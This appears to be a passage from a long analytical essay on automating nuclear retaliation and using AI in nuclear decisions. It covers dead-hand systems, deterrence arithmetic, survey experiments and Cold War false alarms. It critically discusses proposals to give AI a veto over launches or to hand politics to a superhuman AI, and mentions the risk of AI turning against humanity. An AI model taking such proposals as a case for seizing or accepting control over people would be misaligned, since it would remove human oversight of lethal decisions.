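Perimeter probably still exists. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that it had been modernised, according to an Interfax report translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*.

Perimeter is a weak precedent for an American machine that launches on warning, because it required explosions and then a human decision before launching. It does support another argument for a dead hand, that it lets leaders be patient. A general secretary who feared he had minutes to live could issue the preliminary command and then do nothing, knowing that the country could still retaliate if the warning proved true. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop the system, described it as a guard against hasty decisions.

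### Throwing away the steering wheel

The theory behind automatic retaliation predates computer control. Once a country has been destroyed, retaliating would only kill millions more people and might provoke another strike on the survivors, so an attacker might doubt that the victim would do it. Leonid Brezhnev gave some grounds for that doubt. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* recounts an exercise in which he trembled when asked to push a launch button and wanted the defence minister's assurance that it was only an exercise.

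The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s how a threat can be believable even when carrying it out would be irrational. He compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time, because only the other driver can still swerve. A retaliation machine gives a government the same advantage by taking away its choice about whether to retaliate. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes that a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

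Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". Two climbers are roped together on a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can edge towards the drop until the risk of a slip frightens the other into giving way. In brinkmanship, a state does the same by deliberately raising the shared risk of nuclear war to coerce its opponent. An automatic system works like the missing steering wheel if it is sure to respond as designed. If it might go off by mistake, it creates the kind of shared risk that brinkmanship relies on.

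### How likely retaliation has to be

A small amount of algebra shows how much certainty deterrence needs. Suppose an attacker gains G if its strike goes unanswered, loses L if the victim retaliates, and gets zero by leaving the other side alone. Let p be the probability of retaliation, as the attacker sees it. The expected result of attacking is

(1 − p)G − pL

and this is negative whenever p is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. Nuclear retaliation would be so much worse than any prize that an attacker would need to be 99 percent sure of escaping it.

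This weakens the case for a machine considerably. If an attacker believes that the president would die or freeze nine times out of ten, the chance of retaliation is still 10 percent, ten times the threshold, and the expected result of attacking is −91. A perfectly reliable machine would lower that to −1,000, but attacking was already a bad choice. Automation makes a difference only to an attacker who thinks the chance of retaliation is below the threshold, and believing that about a large nuclear power would take extraordinary confidence.

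The threshold is so low partly because the attacker in this example loses nothing by staying at peace. A leader in a crisis who expects to be attacked compares striking first with being struck. If waiting carries an expected loss of 500, the threshold rises to (10 + 500)/1,010, or about 50 percent, and doubts about whether a president would respond matter a great deal. A dead hand is most useful in this situation, but it may also help create it, because a leader facing a rival's automatic system that could fire by mistake has reason to expect a loss from waiting.

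Deterring attacks is not enough to make automation worthwhile, since a machine can also start a war that nobody intended. Call the yearly chance of deliberate attack D under human control and D′ under automation, and call the yearly chance of accidental launch that automation adds A. Automation lowers the risk of war only if

D − D′ > A

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a deliberate attack is 1 in 1,000 and that a machine would halve it. The machine would then reduce the overall risk only if it added less than a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of accidental launch. Even perfect deterrence could remove only the original 1 in 1,000, so the better human deterrence already works, the more reliable a machine has to be to improve on it. The rate of accidental launches is hard to estimate for a system that no state is known to have run.

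A could also be negative, because a state that now plans to launch on warning might have fewer accidents if it switched to a dead hand that waits for explosions. This is the argument from patience again, and it favours a system like Perimeter over the faster one that Lowther and McGiffin describe.

### Submarines and surviving officers

Missile submarines are the obvious alternative to automatic retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin admitted in 2019 that a force built around a second strike could deter by itself. They objected that relying on one would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the arsenal and the command network. It would also require radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade, for instance by moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways.

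The objection about American deaths applies to a dead hand too. Retaliation doesn't stop warheads already on their way, so a dead hand would save those people only by deterring the attack, and submarines may deter it equally well. A surviving force doesn't need to be large, either. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an American attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

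Losing the leadership is the more serious problem, because submarine crews wait for an order. Blair describes declassified studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American political and military leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents addressed this without automation by secretly giving senior and mid-grade generals and admirals authority to launch under certain conditions. An officer might use that authority without good cause. Still, an attacker who wanted to escape retaliation would have to find every submarine or silence everybody who could give an order, and be 99 percent sure of having done it.

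The deterrence case for automatic launch is therefore weak for the United States. It is stronger for a state with a few missiles in known places and a leader whom one strike could kill. But if an attack would destroy those missiles, a system that waits for explosions would have nothing left to launch. Such a state would have to let the system launch on warning, probably with fewer satellites and radars to check the warning against, so the states that stand to gain the most deterrence could also add the most accidental launches.

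### A deterrent has to be known

The p in the formula is the attacker's belief about whether retaliation will follow. A secret machine that is certain to retaliate does not change that belief, so it cannot deter anyone. Stanley Kubrick based the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* on this problem. The Soviets in the film have switched on a doomsday machine but not yet announced it.

The real Soviet Union came fairly close to that. According to Podvig, the officials who discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s thought of activating it in a period of threat and notifying the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership, but that idea failed along with the automatic mode. He adds that Moscow never tried to explain its command procedures, which stressed delay and retaliation, to Washington, and that Washington might not have believed the explanation. American officials were sceptical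 when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Lowther and McGiffin maintain that once the United States learned of Perimeter, it signalled that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, the system deterred only after the United States learned of it. Before then, it could still benefit Soviet leaders by reassuring them.

A state would find it hard to prove that it has an automatic retaliation system, even though announcing one is easy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that no state would hand over the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Other states would also have reason to suspect a bluff, because leaders are known to dislike giving up control and a state can gain from claiming to have such a system. A public announcement would add some credibility by putting the leader's reputation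 at stake, and the other side's spies might confirm it. If a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, even a claim that most people think is a bluff might deter one, though by the same reasoning a human president would usually be enough too.

### Testing the threat on members of parliament

Political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have run the most direct test of whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. *Delegating Destruction* (*International Organization*, January 2026) reports their three survey experiments in Britain. Neither Schwartz nor Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wants any state to automate nuclear retaliation.

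Respondents read that in 2030 Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Respondents who read this version were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such strikes, and said whether they would support the strikes.

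The second study removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. This made the two versions more alike and the test harder. The third study kept this milder wording but, because its sample was small, showed each member of parliament (MP) both versions in random order. The table gives the effect of automation in each study.

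| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance that Russia fires if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up significantly | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Down significantly | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
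| Perceived chance that Russia fires by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up significantly | No significant change |

In Study 1, 20 percent of those who read about the automatic system strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about Putin's own decision. Yet 42 to 47 percent still supported crossing it. Anyone who supported crossing despite putting the chance of a nuclear strike at 50 percent must have valued defending Estonia about as much as avoiding the strike, or was not weighing the choice in this way. The 1 percent threshold depends on the values chosen for G and L, and many people evidently use different ones.

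The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret, because automation made MPs less willing to defy the threat without making them think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when facing a computer they could not bargain with, and so leaned towards avoiding the worst outcome. Or perhaps MPs thought that an unprecedented machine would provide a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The experiment's results fit both explanations. A nine-point change among 117 MPs is a net shift of ten or eleven people.

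An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also includes results for a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague threat, 38.5 percent after the explicit one and 39.1 percent after the automated one. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, the averages were 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0. Putin's explicit mention of nuclear weapons accounted for most of the increase on both measures, and automation added a little.

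The public's answers to Study 1 raise a further difficulty. A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. Automation added 12.3 points to the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line, but slightly more to the perceived chance of a mistaken strike if it did not. Taken literally, these answers mean that automation made both choices more dangerous and gave respondents no additional reason to comply, yet they became more inclined to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident can itself push a target to give way. This makes sense if giving way would end the crisis and get the automated system switched off. If the system would stay on regardless, the target gains less by complying.

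The experiments are indirect evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Respondents are told that the machine exists and is running, which would be the hardest thing to establish in a real crisis. The experiments also test a threat to start a nuclear war over a conventional one, whereas an American dead hand would threaten retaliation for a nuclear attack.

### The aggressor's steering wheel

Putin is the invader in this scenario, and the machine helps him. Schelling's logic applies to aggressors as well as defenders. A driver who throws away the steering wheel wins even if he had just swerved into someone else's lane.

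Automation may even help an aggressor more than a defender. A state's threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack is already fairly believable, so a machine adds little. A threat to start a nuclear war to keep a conquered province is much less believable, because the other side could destroy the state that carried it out. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves, and concluded that nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes it. A standard example is Pakistan's failed attempt to hold ground in Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999, in the hope that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the loss. A machine that launched regardless of the consequences would remove the reason for disbelief.

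An aggressor's automated system would also be more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions. The system in the Estonia scenario fires when it detects a missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and NATO aircraft fly near Russia's borders all the time. The opponent could also automate a promise to intervene, and then neither side could back down. Each side would have a reason to hurry, since the advantage goes to whoever visibly commits first.

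Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to avoid automating a launch, but think a government losing a conventional war might be tempted to do it. They recommend an international ban, although compliance would be very hard to verify. They also recommend sanctions on states caught building such systems, war games to prepare NATO for an automated threat, and stronger second-strike forces, which would give a state less reason to build a dead hand for its own defence. Those forces offer less protection against another state's dead hand. British MPs became less willing to defend Estonia when told that a computer would decide whether to launch, even though Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines.

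## The case that AI would save humanity from its own errors

The salvation argument holds that AI control of nuclear weapons would lower the risk of nuclear war by removing human error, passion and folly from the decision. It responds to the danger that a living leader may be drunk, frightened, vengeful or wrong, whereas a dead hand is meant for when the leader has been killed. People who reason this way propose very different systems, and some of them don't want AI to launch anything.

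### An adviser, a veto or a government

The most modest proposal is for AI to advise leaders. They make some of their mistakes because they lack good information, so an AI that informed them better should reduce those mistakes. Cox and Williams argue for this in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021). According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), they suggest using AI to support nuclear decisions, search a state's own command network for vulnerabilities and help verify arms control agreements from satellite images. But they also write, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making."

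In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to model how Chinese leaders would react to American strikes. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii. If AI models can predict such reactions better than people can, Peters writes, "it's irresponsible not to use them". But he would treat the forecast as one input among several, and he rules out letting a computer make the decision.

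A bolder proposal would let AI refuse a launch. The computer scientist William Gasarch argued for something like this in *“Never give AI the Nuclear Codes” Really?* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He compares two disasters. In the first, an AI holding the launch codes wrongly decides that a strike is needed, and no human can stop it. In the second, a human has a gut feeling that a strike is needed, an AI with far more information correctly disagrees, and the human overrides it and launches. Gasarch thinks the second is more likely, and suggests that perhaps "BOTH the AI and the Human have to agree". His case assumes that leaders will sometimes want to launch when they shouldn't, that the AI would recognise those occasions, and that the leader could not bypass it.

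One reader of the post went further and had no doubt that "AI will do a better job at handling the world". In its fuller form, the argument is that human politics is the danger. People have been able to destroy themselves since the nuclear age began, and if the yearly chance of nuclear war never falls, the war will eventually come. Human institutions can't be trusted to lower that chance for good. After the Cold War, trade and collective leadership seemed to be making the great powers safer, but within about a decade Russia and China moved back towards one-man rule. A superhuman AI could foresee the results of policies better than any government and would have no nation or faction to favour, so countries would come to accept its guidance. AI might turn against humanity, but that danger is uncertain, while human groups have already plainly failed to live together safely. On this view, it is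 prudent to build such an AI as fast as possible.

### Unfit leaders

All three proposals start from human failings, for which the evidence is strong. An American president can order a launch alone, so a great deal depends on one person's state of mind. Donald Trump has said that only his own morality and his own mind can stop him. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, finds a similar problem in newer nuclear states, many of which have personal rulers who face less restraint from institutions and public opinion than democratic leaders do.

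Such rulers are freer to act on their biases. McDermott names four: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating a plan's cost and duration), the illusion of validity (misplaced trust in a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together), and the prominence effect (focusing on one vivid goal and neglecting the others).

Some leaders have been unfit. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the British prime minister wanted to telephone Richard Nixon, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked an aide to put the call off because the president had been "loaded" when they last spoke. Two weeks later, Kissinger and other senior officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, while Nixon slept. The following summer, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Kissinger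 before carrying out any nuclear order from Nixon, though he had no clear legal power to do that. In the Soviet Union, Leonid Brezhnev kept his authority through years of serious illness and dependence on sedatives.

Neither man ordered a launch. Nixon's colleagues protected the country from him by improvising, which worked, but nobody could have counted on it.

A healthy leader would still have only minutes. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide whether a blip on a radar screen called for Armageddon: "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, distinguishes the stress of too much information arriving in too little time, which decades of automation have already reduced, from the moral stress of fearing to kill millions of people by mistake, which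 faster computers do not relieve. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought the warning system had left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

### A hundred thousand deaths or two million

The psychologist Paul Slovic has spent decades studying psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of people harmed. In October 2026 he and Herbert Lin applied the concept to nuclear decisions in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their article relies mainly on a survey experiment that *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full.

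In that experiment, 2,957 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States was on course to win. They could let it continue or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and the rest that it would kill 2 million. Support was 31.6 percent for the smaller strike and 27.6 percent for the larger one.

The researchers also varied how many American troops would die if the war went on. With 40,000 lives at stake, half of the respondents chose the smaller strike and 35.9 percent the larger, so the civilian toll made some difference. With only 100 troops at stake, more than a fifth still preferred a nuclear strike. People who endorsed at least five of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who endorsed one or none.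 Under a system of sole authority, the one person who decides could come from either group.

Respondents later saw both strikes side by side with the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the 2-million strike, 40 percent now chose a nuclear option, mostly the smaller one, compared with 32.2 percent of those who had first seen only the 100,000 strike. Everyone now had the same three options and casualty figures, so the gap of nearly eight points came from what they had seen earlier.

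Slovic and Lin attribute the jump from 27.6 to 40 percent, which they stress, to the larger strike making the smaller one look acceptable. Some of the jump can be explained without this effect, because these respondents had not been offered the smaller strike before, and a person can refuse to kill 2 million people but be willing to kill 100,000 without being inconsistent. The gap between the two groups is better evidence that how options are presented affects the choice.

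The respondents were paid online volunteers with nothing at stake, and they were considering a first strike in a war their country was winning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a president would respond to incoming missiles, but better evidence about the rash first use of nuclear weapons that an AI veto might prevent.

### Better information for the same leader

Respondents in the Iran experiment had exact casualty figures, but many chose as though the figures hardly mattered. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI cannot by itself make a leader give suffering its proper weight. This is a serious problem for the proposal that AI should advise leaders, because its advice would correct only the mistakes that come from ignorance.

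They also think AI could make human failings worse. Warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for an attack and a reason to act. Participants in a Carnegie Endowment workshop, which worked through a fictional crisis over Taiwan, found that AI can save time by sorting data but also produces more data, which somebody then has to weigh and authenticate.

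AI can also make errors that prompt action. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode that September. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. People made every decision, and the AI had only the advisory role that moderate supporters recommend.

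The experiment's lesson about presentation applies to Peters's proposal, in which a commander ordered to carry out a nuclear strike would ask the model which options were most likely to end the war and which might provoke a full-scale reply. Such a list could help the commander avoid the worst option. But if a president who had not yet decided to use nuclear weapons saw the same list, the mildest strike might look like a reasonable compromise, and the software would have influenced the decision without recommending anything.

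Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would advise restraint, trained on past false alarms and failures of early warning. When the sensors reported an attack, it would look for evidence that the alarm was false and present it to the decision-maker. The idea is attractive because it gives a frightened leader a reason to wait, and a state whose submarines can retaliate later risks little by waiting. Its weakness is the training data, because there have been few serious false alarms and the next one may have a new cause. Lin, in his earlier article, doubts that more sensor data would always help. In 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because the tape imitated exactly what the sensors would report in one.

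AI advice is useful only if a person can weigh it and reject it. An automated system that launches on the same analysis removes that person, so evidence that AI improves advice doesn't show that AI should control the launch. Hruby and Miller (2021) make the same distinction in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They judge AI decision support to be relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but call automated retaliatory launch "highly risky".

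### An AI that could refuse

Unlike advice, a veto could stop a leader who knows the facts and wants to launch anyway. But Gasarch's two disasters cover only half of the four possible disagreements. The table shows all four under his rule that both must agree.

| Who wants to launch | Who is right | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human | The AI | The AI prevents a rash or mistaken launch |
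| Only the human | The human | The AI blocks retaliation for a real attack |
| Only the AI | The human | The human prevents a mistaken launch |
| Only the AI | The AI | The human blocks retaliation for a real attack |

Requiring both a human and an AI to consent prevents every mistaken launch on which they disagree, but it also leads to more missed attacks. The rule doesn't help when both are wrong, as they might be if a training tape looked convincing. Because it guards against both human and AI mistakes, Gasarch's question about which is more likely to cause disaster becomes less important. One of his readers thought a mistaken AI was the greater danger, because current systems are easier to fool than people and people who could have launched in past crises chose not to. Someone who agreed with that reader could still support the rule.

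A harder problem is that a human may be able to override the AI. In Gasarch's own scenario the human gets past it, perhaps by pulling the plug. If a president can switch off the AI's veto, it would usefully delay a rash decision but would not stop a determined president. If nobody can switch it off, all retaliation depends on software that an enemy might disable or deceive. Designers could reduce this problem by applying the veto only when no sensor has reported an attack. The AI could then block a drunken or vengeful first strike but not a response to incoming missiles. However, the state would lose some of its ability to threaten nuclear first use on behalf of its allies, which some governments would find unacceptable.

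A second human could do much the same job as an AI with a veto. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, look to Congress and senior officials to restrain a president whose psychology they consider dangerous. An official may be asleep or in awe of the president, who can also dismiss him. An AI would be awake, and nobody could intimidate it, but a president who can replace an official can probably also have software replaced. So the case for preferring an AI veto to a human one depends on whether the AI's judgement is better, which nobody has tested.

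The film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Gasarch recommends to anyone who trusts people more than machines, supports only part of his case. As another of his readers pointed out, a human starts the attack in the film, but an automatic doomsday machine then answers it. A veto might have stopped the rogue general, but the doomsday machine is a form of automated retaliation, and it turned his attack into the end of the world. An argument for requiring a second consent before a launch is, if anything, an argument against automated retaliation, which removes human consent altogether.

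### Whether AI would err less

Every version of the argument that AI would save humanity from its own errors infers that because humans err, AI would err less. This doesn't follow, because a machine that never panics could still misread a radar track more often than a person who does. Similarly, a hospital that knows tired surgeons make mistakes can't conclude that a particular surgical robot would make fewer until someone compares the two on the same operations.

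The comparison also requires agreement on what counts as an error. One respondent in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* wrote that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok". That might reflect numbing or a considered view that a government owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians. An AI could count 2 million deaths as twenty times worse than 100,000 without feeling anything, but its developers would have to decide how much an Iranian life counted against an American one. If they chose the respondent's weights, the AI could recommend the same strike.

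The best reason to expect good judgement from AI is its recent progress. During 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and took over much of the work of writing software. But mathematicians and programmers can check the answers. Proof checkers verify each step of a proof, and programmers can run tests on code. Developers use these checks to train the models, and users discard answers that fail them. An AI that finds a correct proof in only 1 percent of its attempts has about a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.99^500) of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and the checker will identify it. A launch decision allows only one attempt, and nobody can check the answer until it is too late to change it.

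Some of the tasks that support the decision are more like mathematics and code. Rockets take off somewhere almost every day, so developers can test whether a model distinguishes a satellite launcher from a missile. Hruby and Miller find little data on early-warning failures, but they note that real sensor data exist on ballistic missile launches, though developers may need simulations for newer missiles. AI's success elsewhere is therefore a fairly good reason to expect it to improve the sorting of sensor data, at least in peacetime.

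It is a much weaker reason to trust a forecast of what an enemy will do. If Peters's model gave a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and no strike came, that outcome would not show whether the forecast was good. Forecasters can score such percentages only over many similar cases, and there is no record of nuclear powers bombing each other's naval bases. A researcher who runs AI simulations of a war over Taiwan claims less for them in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI: "The goal is not prediction. It is exploration."

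Defenders of AI can fairly reply that no leader of a nuclear-armed state has ever faced a confirmed nuclear attack either, and that an AI could at least rehearse millions of simulated ones. General reasoning skill might also carry over, so a model that finds gaps in proofs may notice that a reported missile is following a physically impossible path. But a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect, and practice against it can make a system more confident without making it more accurate. Even without practice, human leaders have the advantage of being able to guess how a frightened opponent might be thinking, because they are frightened themselves and want to survive.

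Both sides lack evidence, but those who want to replace human control bear the burden of showing that the replacement is safer. States already have human control and, despite its faults, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators of nuclear power plants do for accidents. That is the right kind of standard, but it would be very hard to show that a system meets it. To be 95 percent confident that a system errs in fewer than one in 1,000 serious alarms, testers would need to run it through about 3,000 realistic alarms, nearly all of them invented, without a single error.

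AI's success in mathematics and programming could even make automation bias worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that people tend to overrate a technology early in its life. This does little harm when a calculator splits a restaurant bill, but it could do great harm when an algorithm identifies missile launches. An officer who knows that AI has solved problems no human could solve may find it harder to overrule an AI system that reports an attack.

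### Handing over politics

The proposal to replace human politics with AI is the only one of the three that would take the decision away from people entirely. The mathematics of its opening premise is sound. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and it would keep falling towards zero over longer periods. But the yearly chance need not stay constant. Governments have raised and lowered it many times by building and dismantling weapons and by starting and settling disputes.

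The premise that AI would have no interests of its own to favour is harder to accept. A company or a government would build the system, choose its goals and control its updates, and rival states would see it as that government's instrument. If it gave its owner a decisive advantage, those rivals would have reason to stop it while they still could, perhaps by force. The argument is based on the failure of political cooperation, but the great powers would have to cooperate to accept a common AI ruler. If they trusted each other enough to do that, they could probably also agree to cut their arsenals.

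Some supporters also argue that nuclear war probably destroys more civilizations than AI does, because astronomers see no sign of alien machines. An AI that destroyed its makers would still exist and might spread through space, whereas a nuclear war would leave nothing to find. But astronomers would also see no machines if intelligent life hardly ever arose, so the absence of machines is poor evidence about either danger.

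Even someone who accepted all the premises might not want to hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, and that handing power to AI today carries a 10 percent chance of permanent disaster. Waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of nuclear risk, but if safety research in that time cut the danger from AI to 8 percent, it would remove two points of AI risk. If the nuclear risk were high enough or the research unproductive enough, acting sooner would be safer, so the case for speed depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

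Slovic also thinks human minds are badly suited to controlling these weapons, but he concludes that the weapons should be abolished. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Arithmetic of Compassion's page about his 2026 essay of the same name, warns that nuclear wars may be inevitable "unless we eliminate the weapons themselves". Abolition also faces political obstacles, but it does not depend on a machine with better judgement than any person has shown.

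Replacing politics would also be different from automating one country's missiles. The hope is that replacing politics would end the rivalry between states, and then nobody would need a retaliation system. An AI that controlled only the American arsenal would still have to deter Russia and China, and the rivalry would continue.

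## What the record of near misses shows about human and machine error

Opponents of automated retaliation and people who want AI to restrain leaders cite the same few incidents, six of them most often. Opponents emphasize the computers that reported false attacks and the officers who didn't believe them, while the other side emphasizes the frightened or misinformed people who came close to firing. Declassified documents and later research have undermined some of the best examples on both sides.

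### A captain who thought the war had begun

The near miss that best supports replacing people with machines involved no computer. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, the submarine B-59 ran down its batteries and had to surface among the American ships and aircraft hunting it. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard, and he described the scene in a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. He recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights, destroyers cutting across the submarine's path and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire.

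The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had just climbed the tower. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, Savitsky thought that war with the United States had started. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. There was little else to prevent a launch. Podvig notes that Soviet crews had custody of naval nuclear weapons once they were aboard, and that the weapons of that period had no blocking devices.

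The evidence for the torpedo order is second-hand. Arkhipov was the only eyewitness from the tower to speak about the incident, and in his talk he avoided both the nuclear torpedo and his own part. The four submariners who confirm the order, Ketov among them, did not see the exchange, and Russia still keeps the operation's files secret. But even Arkhipov, a reluctant witness who resented the publicity, acknowledged that the captain could have dived by instinct. After that, he said, nobody aboard would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it. On this evidence, B-59 came closer to firing a nuclear weapon than anyone did in the other five cases. Arkhipov corrected the captain's mistake, helped by a blocked stairway.

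### Missiles that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Software that simulated a Soviet attack, then in use to test NORAD's computers, had got into the live warning display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander was unsure whether to blame a person, the computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

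In a memorandum forwarded by William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers caught the error (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). Some sensors sent their data directly to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and showed none. Officers noticed anomalies like this within about a minute, and a conference of command posts judged the attack spurious in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

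These details count against Lin's view that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have believed the attack was real. The simulated missiles entered the system at a point after the sensors, so an AI that read the satellites and radars directly would have found no attack. Only an AI that relied on NORAD's processed display could have been misled.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the screen at Strategic Air Command on 3 June showed 2 missiles, soon 200, and then 2,020 six minutes after the first false reading. Bomber crews started their engines, and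 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The senators insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The warning procedure had three levels of conference, and nobody had ever convened the third, which would bring in the president. Brown, however, told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

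One famous story suggests that an alarm reached more senior officials than the senators' report implies. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dated this to November 1979, but it fits 3 June 1980 better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m., the false numbers consisted of twos and zeros, and Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the conference call. Gates, who was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, may have merged two incidents. Brzezinski had made up his mind about retaliation but was still waiting for better data, so the story can be used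 to support either side.

### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five.

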